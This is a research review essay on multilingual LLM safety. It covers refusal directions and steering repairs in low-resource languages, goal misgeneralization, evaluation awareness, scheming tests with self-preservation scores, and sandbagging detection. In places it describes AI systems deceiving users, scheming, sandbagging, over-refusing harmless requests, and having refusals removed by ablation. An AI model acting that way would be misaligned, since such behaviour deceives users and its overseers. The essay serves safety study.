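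Aziz and colleagues tested this account by adding multiples of v to the activations. Refusals in low-resource languages rose, and they peaked at a larger multiple than refusals in high-resource languages. This shows that the models can refuse in these languages when v is added. It is not separate evidence that they recognise harmful requests, because earlier work had found that adding such a direction also makes models refuse harmless ones.

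The high AUC may reflect differences in topic as well as harmfulness. The harmful requests came from collections of dangerous prompts such as AdvBench, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. A model that recognised only the Khmer words for "bomb" and "recipe" might therefore separate many of them. A harder test would use pairs of requests that differ only in the harmful part. *How I Aligned Your Model* describes making such pairs by replacing the harmful phrase in a request with a blank, then filling it once with something dangerous and once with something innocent. The pairs would need checking, because native or fluent speakers agreed with only 65% of the labels on the supposedly harmless versions.

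### Moving the threshold

If harmful requests in Swahili score too low to trigger a refusal, a program can set a separate threshold for Swahili. Aziz and colleagues built such a program, which works in three steps:

1. It projects the request's activation onto ten directions derived from the high-resource languages and calculates a new harmfulness score from them.
2. It compares this score with a threshold set using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language.
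3. If the score is above the threshold, it adds the harmfulness direction to the activations while the model writes. Otherwise, it removes the direction.

The model's own parameters stay the same. The table shows average selectivity in the six low-resource languages, in percentage points:

| Model | Unmodified | High-resource examples only | With 64 target-language examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
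| Gemma 2 9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |
| Average | 34.0 | 44.4 | 54.5 |

With the same examples, the best earlier method, CAST, averaged 33.6, no better than the unmodified models, so beating CAST is weak evidence by itself. The gain of about 20 points over the unmodified models is stronger evidence. It came mostly from harmful requests, whose refusal rate rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 9.9% to 12.7%.

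The repair also worked on harmful prompts that native speakers had written or edited. These prompts came from IndoSafety, which covers formal and colloquial Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau. Many of the edited prompts began as machine translations. The unmodified models refused between 6.0% and 16.2% of the prompts, and the repaired models refused between 60.4% and 88.7%.

Aziz and colleagues also report that the repair didn't harm the models' general ability, because their scores on a multilingual version of MMLU barely changed. But those scores were between 23% and 35% before the repair, and guessing among four options gives 25%. A model scoring close to chance has little accuracy to lose, so this test couldn't have detected much damage.

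### Failures that remain

The repaired models still failed to refuse about a third of harmful requests. Aziz and colleagues divided these failures according to whether the program had classified the request correctly:

| Model | Harmful requests not refused | Of these, classified as harmless | Of these, direction added without effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1,281 of 3,432 | 32.2% | 67.8% |
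| Gemma 2 9B | 315 of 3,432 | 93.7% | 6.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,786 of 3,432 | 49.7% | 50.3% |

Better classification would fix most of Gemma's remaining failures but not Qwen's. In Amharic, the program flagged 83.6% of the harmful requests to Qwen, but for 52.1% of all harmful requests, it added the direction and Qwen still didn't refuse. In many of these cases, the added direction may have pushed Qwen towards a refusal that it couldn't write in Amharic, and the judge counts garbled text as a non-refusal. Checking how many of these answers were readable would test this.

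In a few cases, the unmodified models refused harmless requests about as often as harmful ones. Qwen refused 43.5% of harmful requests and 39.8% of harmless ones in Yoruba, and 4.4% of harmful requests and 5.4% of harmless ones in Amharic. Gemma also refused an unusually high share of harmless requests in Yoruba (30.4%). Some of the Yoruba refusals may be apologies for not understanding the request, because the judge counted answers as refusals when the model said it couldn't help.

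After the repair, Qwen refused 87.2% of harmful requests in Yoruba, but it also refused 48.6% of harmless ones.

### Whether languages share one direction

The repair works only if a direction calculated from high-resource languages also works in other languages. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) made the broadest claim that it does, in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*. They calculated the same difference between averages, but called it the refusal direction because they selected the version whose removal most reduced refusals. Other researchers have found that models encode harmfulness and refusal separately, so a direction selected for its effect on refusals may reflect the model's tendency to refuse more than its recognition of harm.

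Wang and colleagues translated harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 languages. Removing the refusal direction derived from the English prompts made models comply with far more harmful requests in nearly every language. Removing directions derived from German, Chinese or Thai prompts worked about as well, usually raising compliance to around 90% or more.

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language tested. Before any intervention, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba, compared with 1.9% in English. Adding the English direction to Gemma 2 9B reduced compliance to 0% in most languages, but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba.

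Wang and colleagues suggest that models are vulnerable in other languages because they separate harmful requests from harmless ones less clearly than in English. Aziz and colleagues dispute this as a full explanation. The evidence for it is the silhouette score, which compares a request's average distance a to its own group with its average distance b to the other group:

silhouette = (b − a) ÷ max(a, b)

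A score near 1 means the groups are far apart, and a score near 0 means they overlap. In Llama, English scored 0.50, Yoruba 0.32 and German 0.22. Llama complied with 3.5% of harmful requests in German, so poor separation can't be the main reason for its 82.9% compliance in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues attribute Yoruba's score to a compact group of harmful requests. Even so, weak recognition explains these results no better than the possibility that Llama registers the harm but doesn't act on it.

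Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the experiment in Qwen2.5 14B with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. These are the percentages of harmful requests the model complied with:

| Language | Unmodified | English direction removed | English direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 24.7 | 99.8 | 1 |
| Bashkir | 87.9 | 97.7 | 41 |
| Tajik | 92.0 | 99.1 | 43 |

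Compliance in both studies means any answer that isn't a refusal, so the compliance rate overstates the harm. In Belarusian, 24.7% of requests got an answer that counted as compliance, but only about 16% got a harmful one.

The English direction clearly affects refusals in all three languages, but directions calculated from Bashkir or Tajik have much less effect. The model normally complied with 4.9% of harmful English requests. Removing the Belarusian direction raised this to 93%, while removing the Tajik direction raised it to 33% and removing the Bashkir direction raised it to only 6%. On harmful Bashkir requests, removing the Bashkir direction lowered compliance from 88% to 72%.

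One reason may be that the model refuses so few harmful requests in Bashkir. The difference between the Bashkir averages would then contain differences of topic and wording but little of the signal that produces a refusal. Ivanova also found that how closely the directions align depends on the layer. At layer 30, where she took the English direction, the Bashkir direction was almost at right angles to it. The two aligned better around layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik direction aligned best around layers 20 to 25. A study of only one layer could therefore miss a signal that exists in another. These results come from a single model. Ivanova checked the translations using her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, and was least confident about the Bashkir ones.

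### The evidence from LoDNA

In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) reach a much more pessimistic conclusion about shared directions. They built LoDNA, a set of harmful prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili based on the English collection Do-Not-Answer. Native speakers corrected Google's translations to produce literal versions, then rewrote them to suit local usage and culture.

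For each language, Oppong and colleagues subtracted the average activation for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones, without scaling the result to a length of 1. They then measured how much of the English difference r_en appears in the difference r_L for another language:

retained component = (r_en · r_L) ÷ (r_en · r_en) × 100%

A value of 100% means that the gap between harmful and harmless prompts, measured along the English direction, is as large as in English. At 0% there is no gap along that direction, and a negative value means that harmless prompts score higher on average than harmful ones. The results for literal translations at layer 16 were:

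| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 27.3% | −7.4% | −1.1% |
| Twi | 5.8% | 3.7% | 8.6% |
| Hausa | −1.6% | −0.6% | 1.0% |
| Amharic | −7.4% | 2.1% | −1.2% |

Only Swahili in Llama is above 10%, and half the values are negative. Rewriting the prompts for the local culture changed the figures by at most about three percentage points. Oppong and colleagues conclude that these models have no universal representation of harm. They also argue that the models encode the harmful concepts without connecting them to refusal. Part of their evidence is that the literal and localised prompts produced nearly identical differences, with cosine similarities of 0.95 to 0.996.

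That similarity is weak evidence that the models recognised the harm. Both differences were calculated by subtracting the same average for harmless prompts, which makes them more alike, and localisation barely changed some of the prompts. In one Swahili request about a fake bank account, the only change was replacing *bandia*, the word for "fake", with the loanword *feki*.

The models could do very little in some of these languages. Native speakers found repetition in every model's output, including that of AfriqueQwen, which had extra training on African languages but no safety training. Given a harmful question in Twi, AfriqueQwen copied the question and presented it as a verse from the First Letter to Timothy. It answered the localised version by repeating a single word. Qwen mistook another Twi question for Wolof and replied in French. Mistral's Amharic contained words that don't exist.

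Oppong and colleagues present one Mistral answer as a clear case of a model that understood a request and failed to refuse. When asked in Swahili to help find a buyer for stolen goods, Mistral promised a buyer but then listed only the word for "goods". In their note on this answer, they describe Mistral's understanding as limited, so this example doesn't separate the two explanations either.

They also estimated that the models had, on average, about a 1% probability of beginning with a standard refusal such as "I'm sorry" or its Swahili equivalent. In the study by Aziz and colleagues, Llama refused 38.6% of harmful requests in Swahili. The prompts differ, but a gap this large suggests that a short list of stock phrases misses many real refusals.

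### Whether the two studies conflict

A small retained component and a high AUC can both be correct. The retained component measures the size of the gap between harmful and harmless prompts, while AUC also depends on how widely the scores in each group vary. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves with the same spread (standard deviation), then:

AUC = Φ( gap ÷ (√2 · spread) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose that the gap in English is 10:

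| Gap | Spread | Retained component | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 10% | 0.99 |
| 1 | 3 | 10% | 0.59 |
| −0.74 | 0.3 | −7.4% | 0.04 |

With a spread of 0.3, a model could lose 90% of the gap and still separate the two groups almost perfectly. But it would rarely refuse if its threshold were still set for English. With a spread of 3, the groups would overlap heavily after the same loss. Oppong and colleagues don't report the spread, so their figures alone can't show which situation applies.

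Negative values are harder to reconcile, because they put the two groups in the wrong order and push the AUC below 0.5. The studies overlap in two models and two languages, which allows a direct comparison:

| Model and language | Retained component | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Swahili | 27.3% | 38.6% | 0.8% |
| Qwen, Swahili | −1.1% | 22.9% | 9.0% |
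| Qwen, Amharic | −1.2% | 4.4% | 5.4% |
| Llama, Amharic | −7.4% | 9.8% | 7.0% |

Aziz and colleagues found an AUC far above chance in all four cases, although three of the retained components are negative. There are several possible reasons:

- **Layers.** Aziz and colleagues used layer 10 in Llama, where removing the direction had the greatest effect on refusals. Layer 16 may be too late. This could explain the result for Llama in Amharic, but hardly the ones for Qwen, where the studies used layers 15 and 16.
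- **Directions.** Oppong and colleagues used English alone instead of ten languages, so their direction may contain more that is specific to English. In Llama, though, removing either kind of direction reduced refusals by a similar amount.
- **Harmless prompts.** Aziz and colleagues translated the same harmful and harmless prompts into every language. Oppong and colleagues took their harmless prompts from a safety dataset in English, a collection of parallel sentences in Twi, and question-and-answer datasets in the other languages. Their differences therefore mix harmfulness with differences in topic, length and style that vary from one language to another.

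The choice of harmless prompts is the most likely cause, because it could reverse the sign of a gap even if the model recognised the harm equally well in both languages. Calculating both measures on the same prompts in every layer would show whether this is the cause.

The comparison also supports Oppong and colleagues on one point, because Llama's Swahili has by far the largest retained component and also the best refusal selectivity. Four cases are too few to establish a pattern, but the size of the gap may be a better predictor of a model's behaviour than AUC, which can be high even when the model almost never refuses. On balance, the evidence for recognition is good in languages the models can partly use, such as Swahili, and doubtful in languages where the models produce nonsense.

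### Repairs through training

Changing activations requires access to the model while it runs. Developers can instead train the model to refuse, which changes its parameters permanently. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, tested how well such training carries over between 12 European languages. They started from versions of Llama 3.1 from which others had removed the refusal direction, and then trained them with DPO to prefer refusals over harmful answers. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that received a harmful answer, for Latvian and for the average of the six languages that the study counts as low-resource:

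| Version | 8B, average of six | 8B, Latvian | 70B, average of six | 70B, Latvian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's own | 18.5 | 34.6 | 4.4 | 5.6 |
| Refusal direction removed | 59.0 | 53.9 | 68.7 | 57.3 |
| Then trained in all 12 languages | 6.0 | 8.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Then trained in English only | 3.3 | 6.2 | 9.1 | 7.5 |
| Then trained in all but English | 2.9 | 5.3 | 2.9 | 1.8 |

Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that training in English isn't enough, but this is true only of the larger model, which still gave harmful answers to 19.8% of the requests in Slovenian. The smaller model did better after 2,889 English examples than after twelve times as many in all the languages. English training can evidently restore refusals in other languages, at least in a model that reads them well. The six languages include Polish, which is high-resource by the Common Crawl cutoffs, so the results may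 not apply to Amharic or Yoruba. Also, the preferred answer in every training example was a refusal, which creates the same risk of refusing harmless requests that appeared in Hausa.

*How I Aligned Your Model* tries to avoid that risk by including harmless requests made from the same templates as the harmful ones. Its training set covers 44 languages, and it reports that the training improved resistance to harmful requests and reduced wrongful refusals. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) instead uses requests in ten languages, without any answers to imitate. All but Arabic, Hindi and Bengali are high-resource languages.

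Newer open models show how far the gap can close. *How I Aligned Your Model* tested several with 200 harmful English requests and their translations into up to 59 other languages. The figures are percentages:

| Model | Harmful answers, English | Harmful answers, translated | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 3.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.0 | 0.4 | 31.8 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0 | 13.7 | 4.6 |
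| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0 | 5.3 | 7.7 |
| Apertus 8B | 8.5 | 10.1 | 10.2 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.0 | 1.9 | 25.1 |

Qwen3.5 gave almost no harmful answers in any language and rarely refused harmless requests. Apertus became much safer from one version to the next but refused more than twice as many requests labelled harmless, although some of those may not have been entirely harmless. Olmo's perfect score in English did not predict its 13.7% in translation. These averages include many languages with plenty of training text. They also count only harmful answers as failures, so a gibberish answer is not counted as one.

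## Do these failures resemble misalignment?

The word "misalignment" implies that a system competently pursues the wrong goal. Developers don't intend for a model to answer a harmful request in Swahili that it refuses in English, or to repeat "Boil the beans" until it runs out of tokens, but few people would call the second failure misalignment. Researchers first drew the distinction between pursuing the wrong goal and incompetence in systems much simpler than chatbots.

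### Capability failure and goal misgeneralization

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a program to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a program so that it earns more reward, and gave a reward only for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the program generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end. Its behaviour fitted the goal "go right" better than the goal "get the coin".

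In goal misgeneralization, a skill carries over to new inputs but the system uses it for an unintended goal. In a capability failure, the skill doesn't carry over. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) produced both failures in a program that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck in one place, which is a capability failure. When they gave it a partner that always chose a wrong order, it followed that partner expertly and kept losing points, although it could observe the penalties.

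A program that did nothing, or moved at random, would usually have scored 0 or 1 in the same situation. The example shows why many researchers consider goal misgeneralization more dangerous than incompetence. Langosco and colleagues argue that a capable system with a wrong goal can use its abilities to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes, while incompetence causes only accidents. Their argument concerns what powerful systems could do, and accidents can still cause harm today, as the advice about rat poison showed.

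The two papers define goal misgeneralization differently. Langosco and colleagues require that the system does badly on the intended goal and that its behaviour looks more like the pursuit of some other goal than like the output of a program with no goal. Shah, Varma and colleagues add that the system must be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a better prompt or a little extra training would get it to do the task. They don't require the system to represent a goal internally or want to pursue it.

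Their definition therefore covers some very mild behaviour. They gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, ten examples in which it had to ask for two unknown values before working out a sum. When they gave it 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it still asked "What's 6?" They describe the misgeneralized goal as asking the user at least one question before answering.

### Three tests

These definitions suggest three questions to ask about a failure in a low-resource language:

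- Does the skill survive? A model that can't read or write the language isn't competently pursuing anything in it.
- Are the errors consistent in one direction? A wrong goal should push behaviour the same way each time, while confusion should scatter it.
- Does the behaviour serve an aim beyond the answer? One sign would be a model that tries another route when someone blocks it.

Asking whether a model has an aim beyond giving a good answer is a stricter test than either definition. Shah, Varma and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned before the pandemic to book restaurants for a user. When the user asks for a video call instead, it falsely tells her that vaccinated people can't catch COVID, so that she will go to the restaurant. This assistant has such an aim, but Gopher's question about the number 6 shows no sign of one.

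| Failure | Does the skill survive? | Are the errors consistent? | Is there an aim beyond the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loops | Mostly not | In form, but the repeated phrase varies with the prompt | No sign of one |
| Truncation | Often, if a length limit cut the answer off; otherwise doubtful | Yes, the answer is always too short | No sign of one |
| Wrong language | Often, since the answer may be correct | Usually, towards a language that dominates the training data | No sign of one |
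| Detached text | Fluency survives, but use of the input doesn't | Sometimes, as when the same Tamil sentences appear for different sources | No sign of one |
| Answering harmful requests | Yes, in languages the model can use | Partly, since the model still refuses some requests | No sign of one |
| Agreeing with false claims | Unclear | In some models; others are close to guessing | Unknown |

Consistency alone seems to be poor evidence of a wrong goal, because truncated answers are consistent by definition. Wrong-language answers often meet the first two conditions, but a model that answers a Korean question correctly in English has usually just followed a habit, and naming the language is often enough to correct it. Incapacity best explains loops, because in the fallback order, models tend to repeat themselves more when they are smaller or have had less training, which is hard to explain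 by a goal.

The row on false claims is uncertain because the sycophancy study by Shah, Singh and colleagues didn't test whether models switch sides when the user does. The last column also calls for caution because most of the studies behind it scored single answers, so they could hardly have detected a plan that takes several steps.

Unfamiliar input isn't a sign of misalignment either. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) uses "out-of-distribution alignment failure" to mean a safety failure in an unusual situation that developers didn't foresee. On the paper's benchmark, MOOD, adding a detector of unusual activations to a safety classifier raised the average share of these failures caught from 39% to 45%. The combined system also flagged 98.4% of harmless Swahili conversations. That share fell to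 7.6% after the researchers gave the detector 20 harmless Swahili examples.

### Consistent and scattered errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, found a way to measure how consistent a model's errors are. They have a model answer the same question many times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

incoherence = variance ÷ error

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from that average. A model that always makes the same mistake has an incoherence of 0. A model that steadily pursued a wrong goal would make errors of this kind.

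Suppose a question has four options and A is correct. We can write each answer as four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for the others, and the error is the squared distance from the correct answer (1, 0, 0, 0). A model that always picks B has an error of 1² + 1² = 2, and all of that error is bias.

A model that picks B, C and D equally often has the same error, but its average answer is (0, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓). The squared distance from there to the correct answer is 1 + 3 · (⅓)² = 1.33, which is the bias part. Each single answer is (⅔)² + 2 · (⅓)² = 0.67 away from the average, which is the variance. Two more models complete the comparison:

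| Model's choices | Error | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| B, C and D equally often | 2 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 33% |
| All four equally often | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 50% |
| A nine times in ten, otherwise B | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

Pure guessing gives an incoherence of only 50% on this version of the measure, known as the Brier score. Models that are usually right but make occasional mistakes have the highest incoherence. Hägele and colleagues mainly use a version based on log probabilities, and report that the different versions gave similar patterns.

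They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family up to 32 billion parameters, usually collecting at least 30 answers per question. The tasks were multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, software repairs, and questions about safety, such as whether the model would accept changes to its goals. They also trained small networks to imitate an optimizer, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function.

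In all of these settings, errors were more incoherent when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Questions that need long reasoning tend to be harder, so Hägele and colleagues also compared answers to the same question. Answers with longer reasoning were more incoherent but about equally accurate.

The effect of size was mixed. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more coherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones incoherence stayed level or rose, and the trend was noisy. In the imitation optimizers, added size reduced bias faster than variance, meaning the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

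Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of goals nobody trained for. Their measurements support this for tasks with a clearly correct outcome. They provide much less evidence about hidden goals, because there is no agreed target against which to measure bias. The researchers also think the training rewards had no serious faults for the tasks they studied. A model trained on a faulty reward could make very consistent errors, which they consider a reason to study such faults more closely.

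The benchmarks are in English, so the result may not hold for Yoruba or Amharic. It might well hold, because questions in low-resource languages are harder for the model. Qian and Scherrer also found a weak tendency for reasoning models to write more steps when translating into poorly covered languages. But an unfamiliar language can also make a model fall back on a default, such as replying in English, repeating a phrase or choosing the same option letter every time. A model that can't read the question and always picks B has an incoherence of 0, the same as a model with a wrong goal. High fertility also complicates the comparison, because it makes reasoning longer in tokens even when the number of steps is the same.

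The same measure could be applied to refusals. If a model refuses a harmful request with probability p, and a refusal counts as 1 and anything else as 0, then:

error = 1 − p, bias² = (1 − p)², variance = p · (1 − p)

The three models Aziz and colleagues tested refused about 44% of harmful requests in low-resource languages. A model's incoherence would be 44% if it refused each request 44% of the time, but 0 if it always refused the same 44% of requests and never refused the rest. The study used greedy decoding, so its results can't distinguish these cases. Sampling thirty answers to each request would distinguish them, and testing a few different human translations of each request would show whether the exact wording matters.

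### Whether missing refusals are goal misgeneralization

Unsafe compliance is the failure that most resembles misalignment. Some models can read a harmful request in Swahili and write a usable answer, even though their activations separate harmful requests from harmless ones. These abilities carried over from English without the restraint that safety training added.

This is much like CoinRun. Safety training that is mostly in English fits the rules "refuse harmful requests" and "refuse harmful requests in English" equally well. The two rules lead to the same behaviour in training but different behaviour in Swahili, just as "get the coin" and "go right" led to different behaviour when the coin moved. Langosco and colleagues name two conditions that goal misgeneralization requires, though they say these don't guarantee it. Training must be varied enough to produce robust skills, and an unintended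 goal must match the intended one during training but not afterwards. Both conditions seem to hold here.

In some cases, the model also meets the requirement of being capable of the intended behaviour. ChatGPT gave far fewer unsafe answers on MultiJail after a little extra training, so it was able to refuse in the test's languages.

Shah, Varma and colleagues discuss a similar case in English. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on shoplifting. They suggest that it had seen mostly innocent questions in training, where "give an informative answer" was always a good rule. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness first, so they may have rewarded harmful answers too. If they did, the model learned what it was rewarded for, which would not be goal misgeneralization. Shah, Varma and colleagues leave the question open.

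The main objection is that the model isn't pursuing anything. It answers a question about explosives as it would a harmless one, and no study described so far shows it trying to cause harm or finding another way to help when someone stops it. The cause may be a signal that is too weak to trigger a refusal. Aziz and colleagues' threshold repair, which restored many of the missing refusals, fits this explanation. The gap between languages may also be smaller in newer commercial models, where Marx and Dunaiski found no statistically significant difference in harmful answers.

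Those who see a resemblance can reply that an easy repair is weak evidence against it. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the failure in CoinRun by moving the coin in 2% of the training levels, but the failure was still goal misgeneralization. The CoinRun program had no further aim either, so requiring one would exclude the original examples. The threshold repair was also only partial.

The sceptics have a good answer to this. "Go right" predicts the CoinRun program's behaviour very well, and Shah, Varma and colleagues look for examples in which the system performs almost perfectly on the unintended goal. But "answer everything that isn't in English" predicts Llama 3.1's behaviour in Swahili badly, because the model refused 38.6% of the harmful requests. A weakened signal would produce this mixture of refusals and answers.

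The two explanations also differ in how severity should affect refusals. If the signal is too weak, a model should still refuse the most blatantly harmful requests in Swahili but answer borderline ones. If it has learned a rule that applies only to English, it should answer both kinds equally often. Researchers could test this by having native speakers rate how harmful each request is and comparing refusal rates across the ratings.

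When a model uses a language well, its behaviour loosely fits the broad definition of goal misgeneralization. But goal misgeneralization is alarming because the model uses its skill to get around obstacles, and that is missing here. The comparison fails altogether in a case like Qwen2.5's Amharic, where many of the answers may have been gibberish.

### Awareness of being tested

A misaligned model might behave well only when it detects signs that someone is checking. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (Garg, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) examines part of this possibility in Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Telugu, Kannada and English. All five Indian languages are in the low-resource tier used by Shah, Singh and colleagues, although Hindi is medium-resource by the Common Crawl cutoffs.

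They gave four open models with 24 to 72 billion parameters 199 harmful and 200 harmless requests in each language. Before each request came a short note in the same language. One version only called the model a helpful assistant, and another added that the conversation was a formal safety evaluation. The explicit mention of a test raised refusal rates by the following amounts, in percentage points:

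| Requests | Indian languages | English |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | +14.4 | +10.6 |
| Harmless | +4.5 | +1.1 |

The models could therefore refuse more harmful requests in these languages than they normally did, which supports the view that they retain this ability. The increase was less selective in the Indian languages than in English. Refusals of harmful requests rose about three times as much as refusals of harmless ones in the Indian languages, and nearly ten times as much in English.

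Garg and colleagues warn that safety tests may make models look safer in these languages than they are for ordinary users. The concern is reasonable, but the result doesn't show that the models behave strategically. The researchers told the models about the test, so the study doesn't measure whether they would notice one themselves. A note about a safety evaluation is also a reminder to be careful, and a model could respond to it as it would to any instruction. Another pair of notes partly addresses this problem. Both stated that responses were logged, but only one added that a safety team would review them for compliance with usage policies. With that addition, refusals of harmful requests rose by 4.6 points across the six languages, but the added text also mentioned safety and rules. A note announcing a scored test of helpfulness would be a better control. The models would be reacting to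 being tested if refusals still rose, but just doing what the note implied if refusals fell.

### Tests for scheming

Scheming means covertly pursuing a misaligned goal while appearing to cooperate. In *LLM Scheming Inversely Scales with Pretraining Language Coverage*, Truong, Panda and colleagues (2026) note that most tests for scheming have been only in English. They tested Qwen3-30B-A3B in six languages using Petri, a program in which one language model puts the tested model in staged situations and another scores its behaviour from 1 to 10. The average of five scores was 2.06 in Chinese, 2.08 in English, and between 2.63 and 3.16 in Spanish, Arabic, Portuguese and Vietnamese. The average across those last four languages was 34.2% higher than across Chinese and English.

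Truong and colleagues call the second group low-resource, but each of its languages makes up at least 0.1% of Common Crawl. The gap also depends heavily on one category, self-preservation, where scores were 3.4 in Spanish and 4.4 in Vietnamese but 1.0, the minimum, in English, Chinese and Arabic. Without that category, the gap shrinks from 34% to 18%. Scores for deceiving the user hardly varied between languages, and English and Spanish both scored 2.41. Some other categories, such as encouraging a user's delusions, cover behavior that is harmful but not covert. The study tested one model and used one AI judge, whose standards may differ between languages, so it is weak evidence that models scheme more outside English.

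No one seems to have published a test for scheming or for awareness of being tested in languages such as Yoruba, Amharic and isiXhosa, or a test for deliberate underperformance in any low-resource language. It is unclear whether anyone has tested for sabotage in a low-resource language.

A test in isiXhosa that found no scheming would mean little if the model barely knew the language. To scheme, a model has to notice an opportunity, plan several steps and write something that hides the plan. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a model schemes in 5% of test scenarios in English, and that it can follow only a tenth of the isiXhosa versions well enough to scheme. If its tendency to scheme is the same in both languages, it would scheme in 0.5% of the isiXhosa scenarios. In 200 scenarios per language, researchers would expect ten cases in English and one in isiXhosa, with a 37% chance of seeing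 none in isiXhosa.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that accuracy dropped substantially when models were forced to reason in Yoruba. When they were only told to do so, they mostly reasoned in other languages. A model could therefore plan in English and answer in Yoruba, and a test of only the answers might miss the plan.

Weak language skills can also create false alarms. A judge that saw only the transcript might score gpt-oss-20b's praise of rat poison as deception, although the model had apparently misunderstood the product's name. A useful control for a scheming test is a harmless task with the same structure, such as a game in which the model has to keep a secret over several turns. If the model can't do that in isiXhosa, its failure to scheme in isiXhosa isn't evidence about its goals.

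### Incapacity and deliberate underperformance

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test, for example to hide a dangerous ability. From the outside, it can look just like a lack of ability. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) avoids this problem by using models that underperform until they receive a password. Because the password restores the ability, researchers know that the model had it all along. When an ordinary model does badly in Yoruba, they have no such proof that it could do better.

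Doctors who suspect a patient of faking memory loss sometimes use questions with two options. A patient who has really forgotten should get about half of them right by guessing, so a much lower score suggests that the patient knows the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) tried this approach on three small language models, using English questions with ten options each, where guessing would score 10%. When told to underperform, none of the models scored significantly below 10% in any of the four subjects tested.

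Two of the models, Qwen2.5 7B and Phi-3.5-mini, largely ignored the instruction. Llama 3 8B followed it by favouring the middle of the list, choosing option E 31.8% of the time and option F 26.1%. Its accuracy rose by 32.7 points on physics questions whose correct answer was E, although it was supposed to do badly. Qwen and Phi could avoid correct answers when the instruction was more precise. Qwen scored as low as 2.4% when told to pick the least likely option.

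Cacioli proposes treating sudden shifts towards particular answer positions as a sign of deliberate underperformance. This sign could easily mislead in a low-resource language. Earlier work that the paper cites attributes such preferences partly to uncertainty, so a model that can't read a Khmer question may also fall back on options E and F. The shift would then not show whether the model was failing on purpose.

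Other proposed signs have a similar problem. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) treats sudden improvements between contexts as strong evidence of sandbagging. But a version of Qwen3 8B solved over three times as many Swahili problems when it reasoned in English as it did in Swahili, and this gap can be explained without assuming that the model was hiding its ability. The same paper suggests adding varying amounts of noise to the model. A model that lacks the skill should get gradually worse, whereas one that is sandbagging often improves at first, because the noise disrupts the sandbagging before it damages the ability. That pattern would be more informative than a difference between languages, but it would need testing in rare languages before anyone relied on it. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) also looks for a statistical test that separates sandbagging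 from real incompetence using behaviour alone.

Comparing subjects within one language would help too. If a model's accuracy falls by 30 points between English and Yoruba in both cooking and virology, the language is the obvious cause. If it falls by 10 points in cooking and 50 in virology, the difference would deserve investigation, although a lack of established Yoruba terms for virology could explain it.

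Models' reports of their own language skills suggest that they aren't hiding ability. *Lost in the Tower of Babel* (2026), which tested models in 203 languages, found that they claimed to support languages whose text they couldn't reliably identify. They often produced poor translations or text in the wrong language when declining would arguably have been better. A model hiding its command of a language would be expected to understate its ability.
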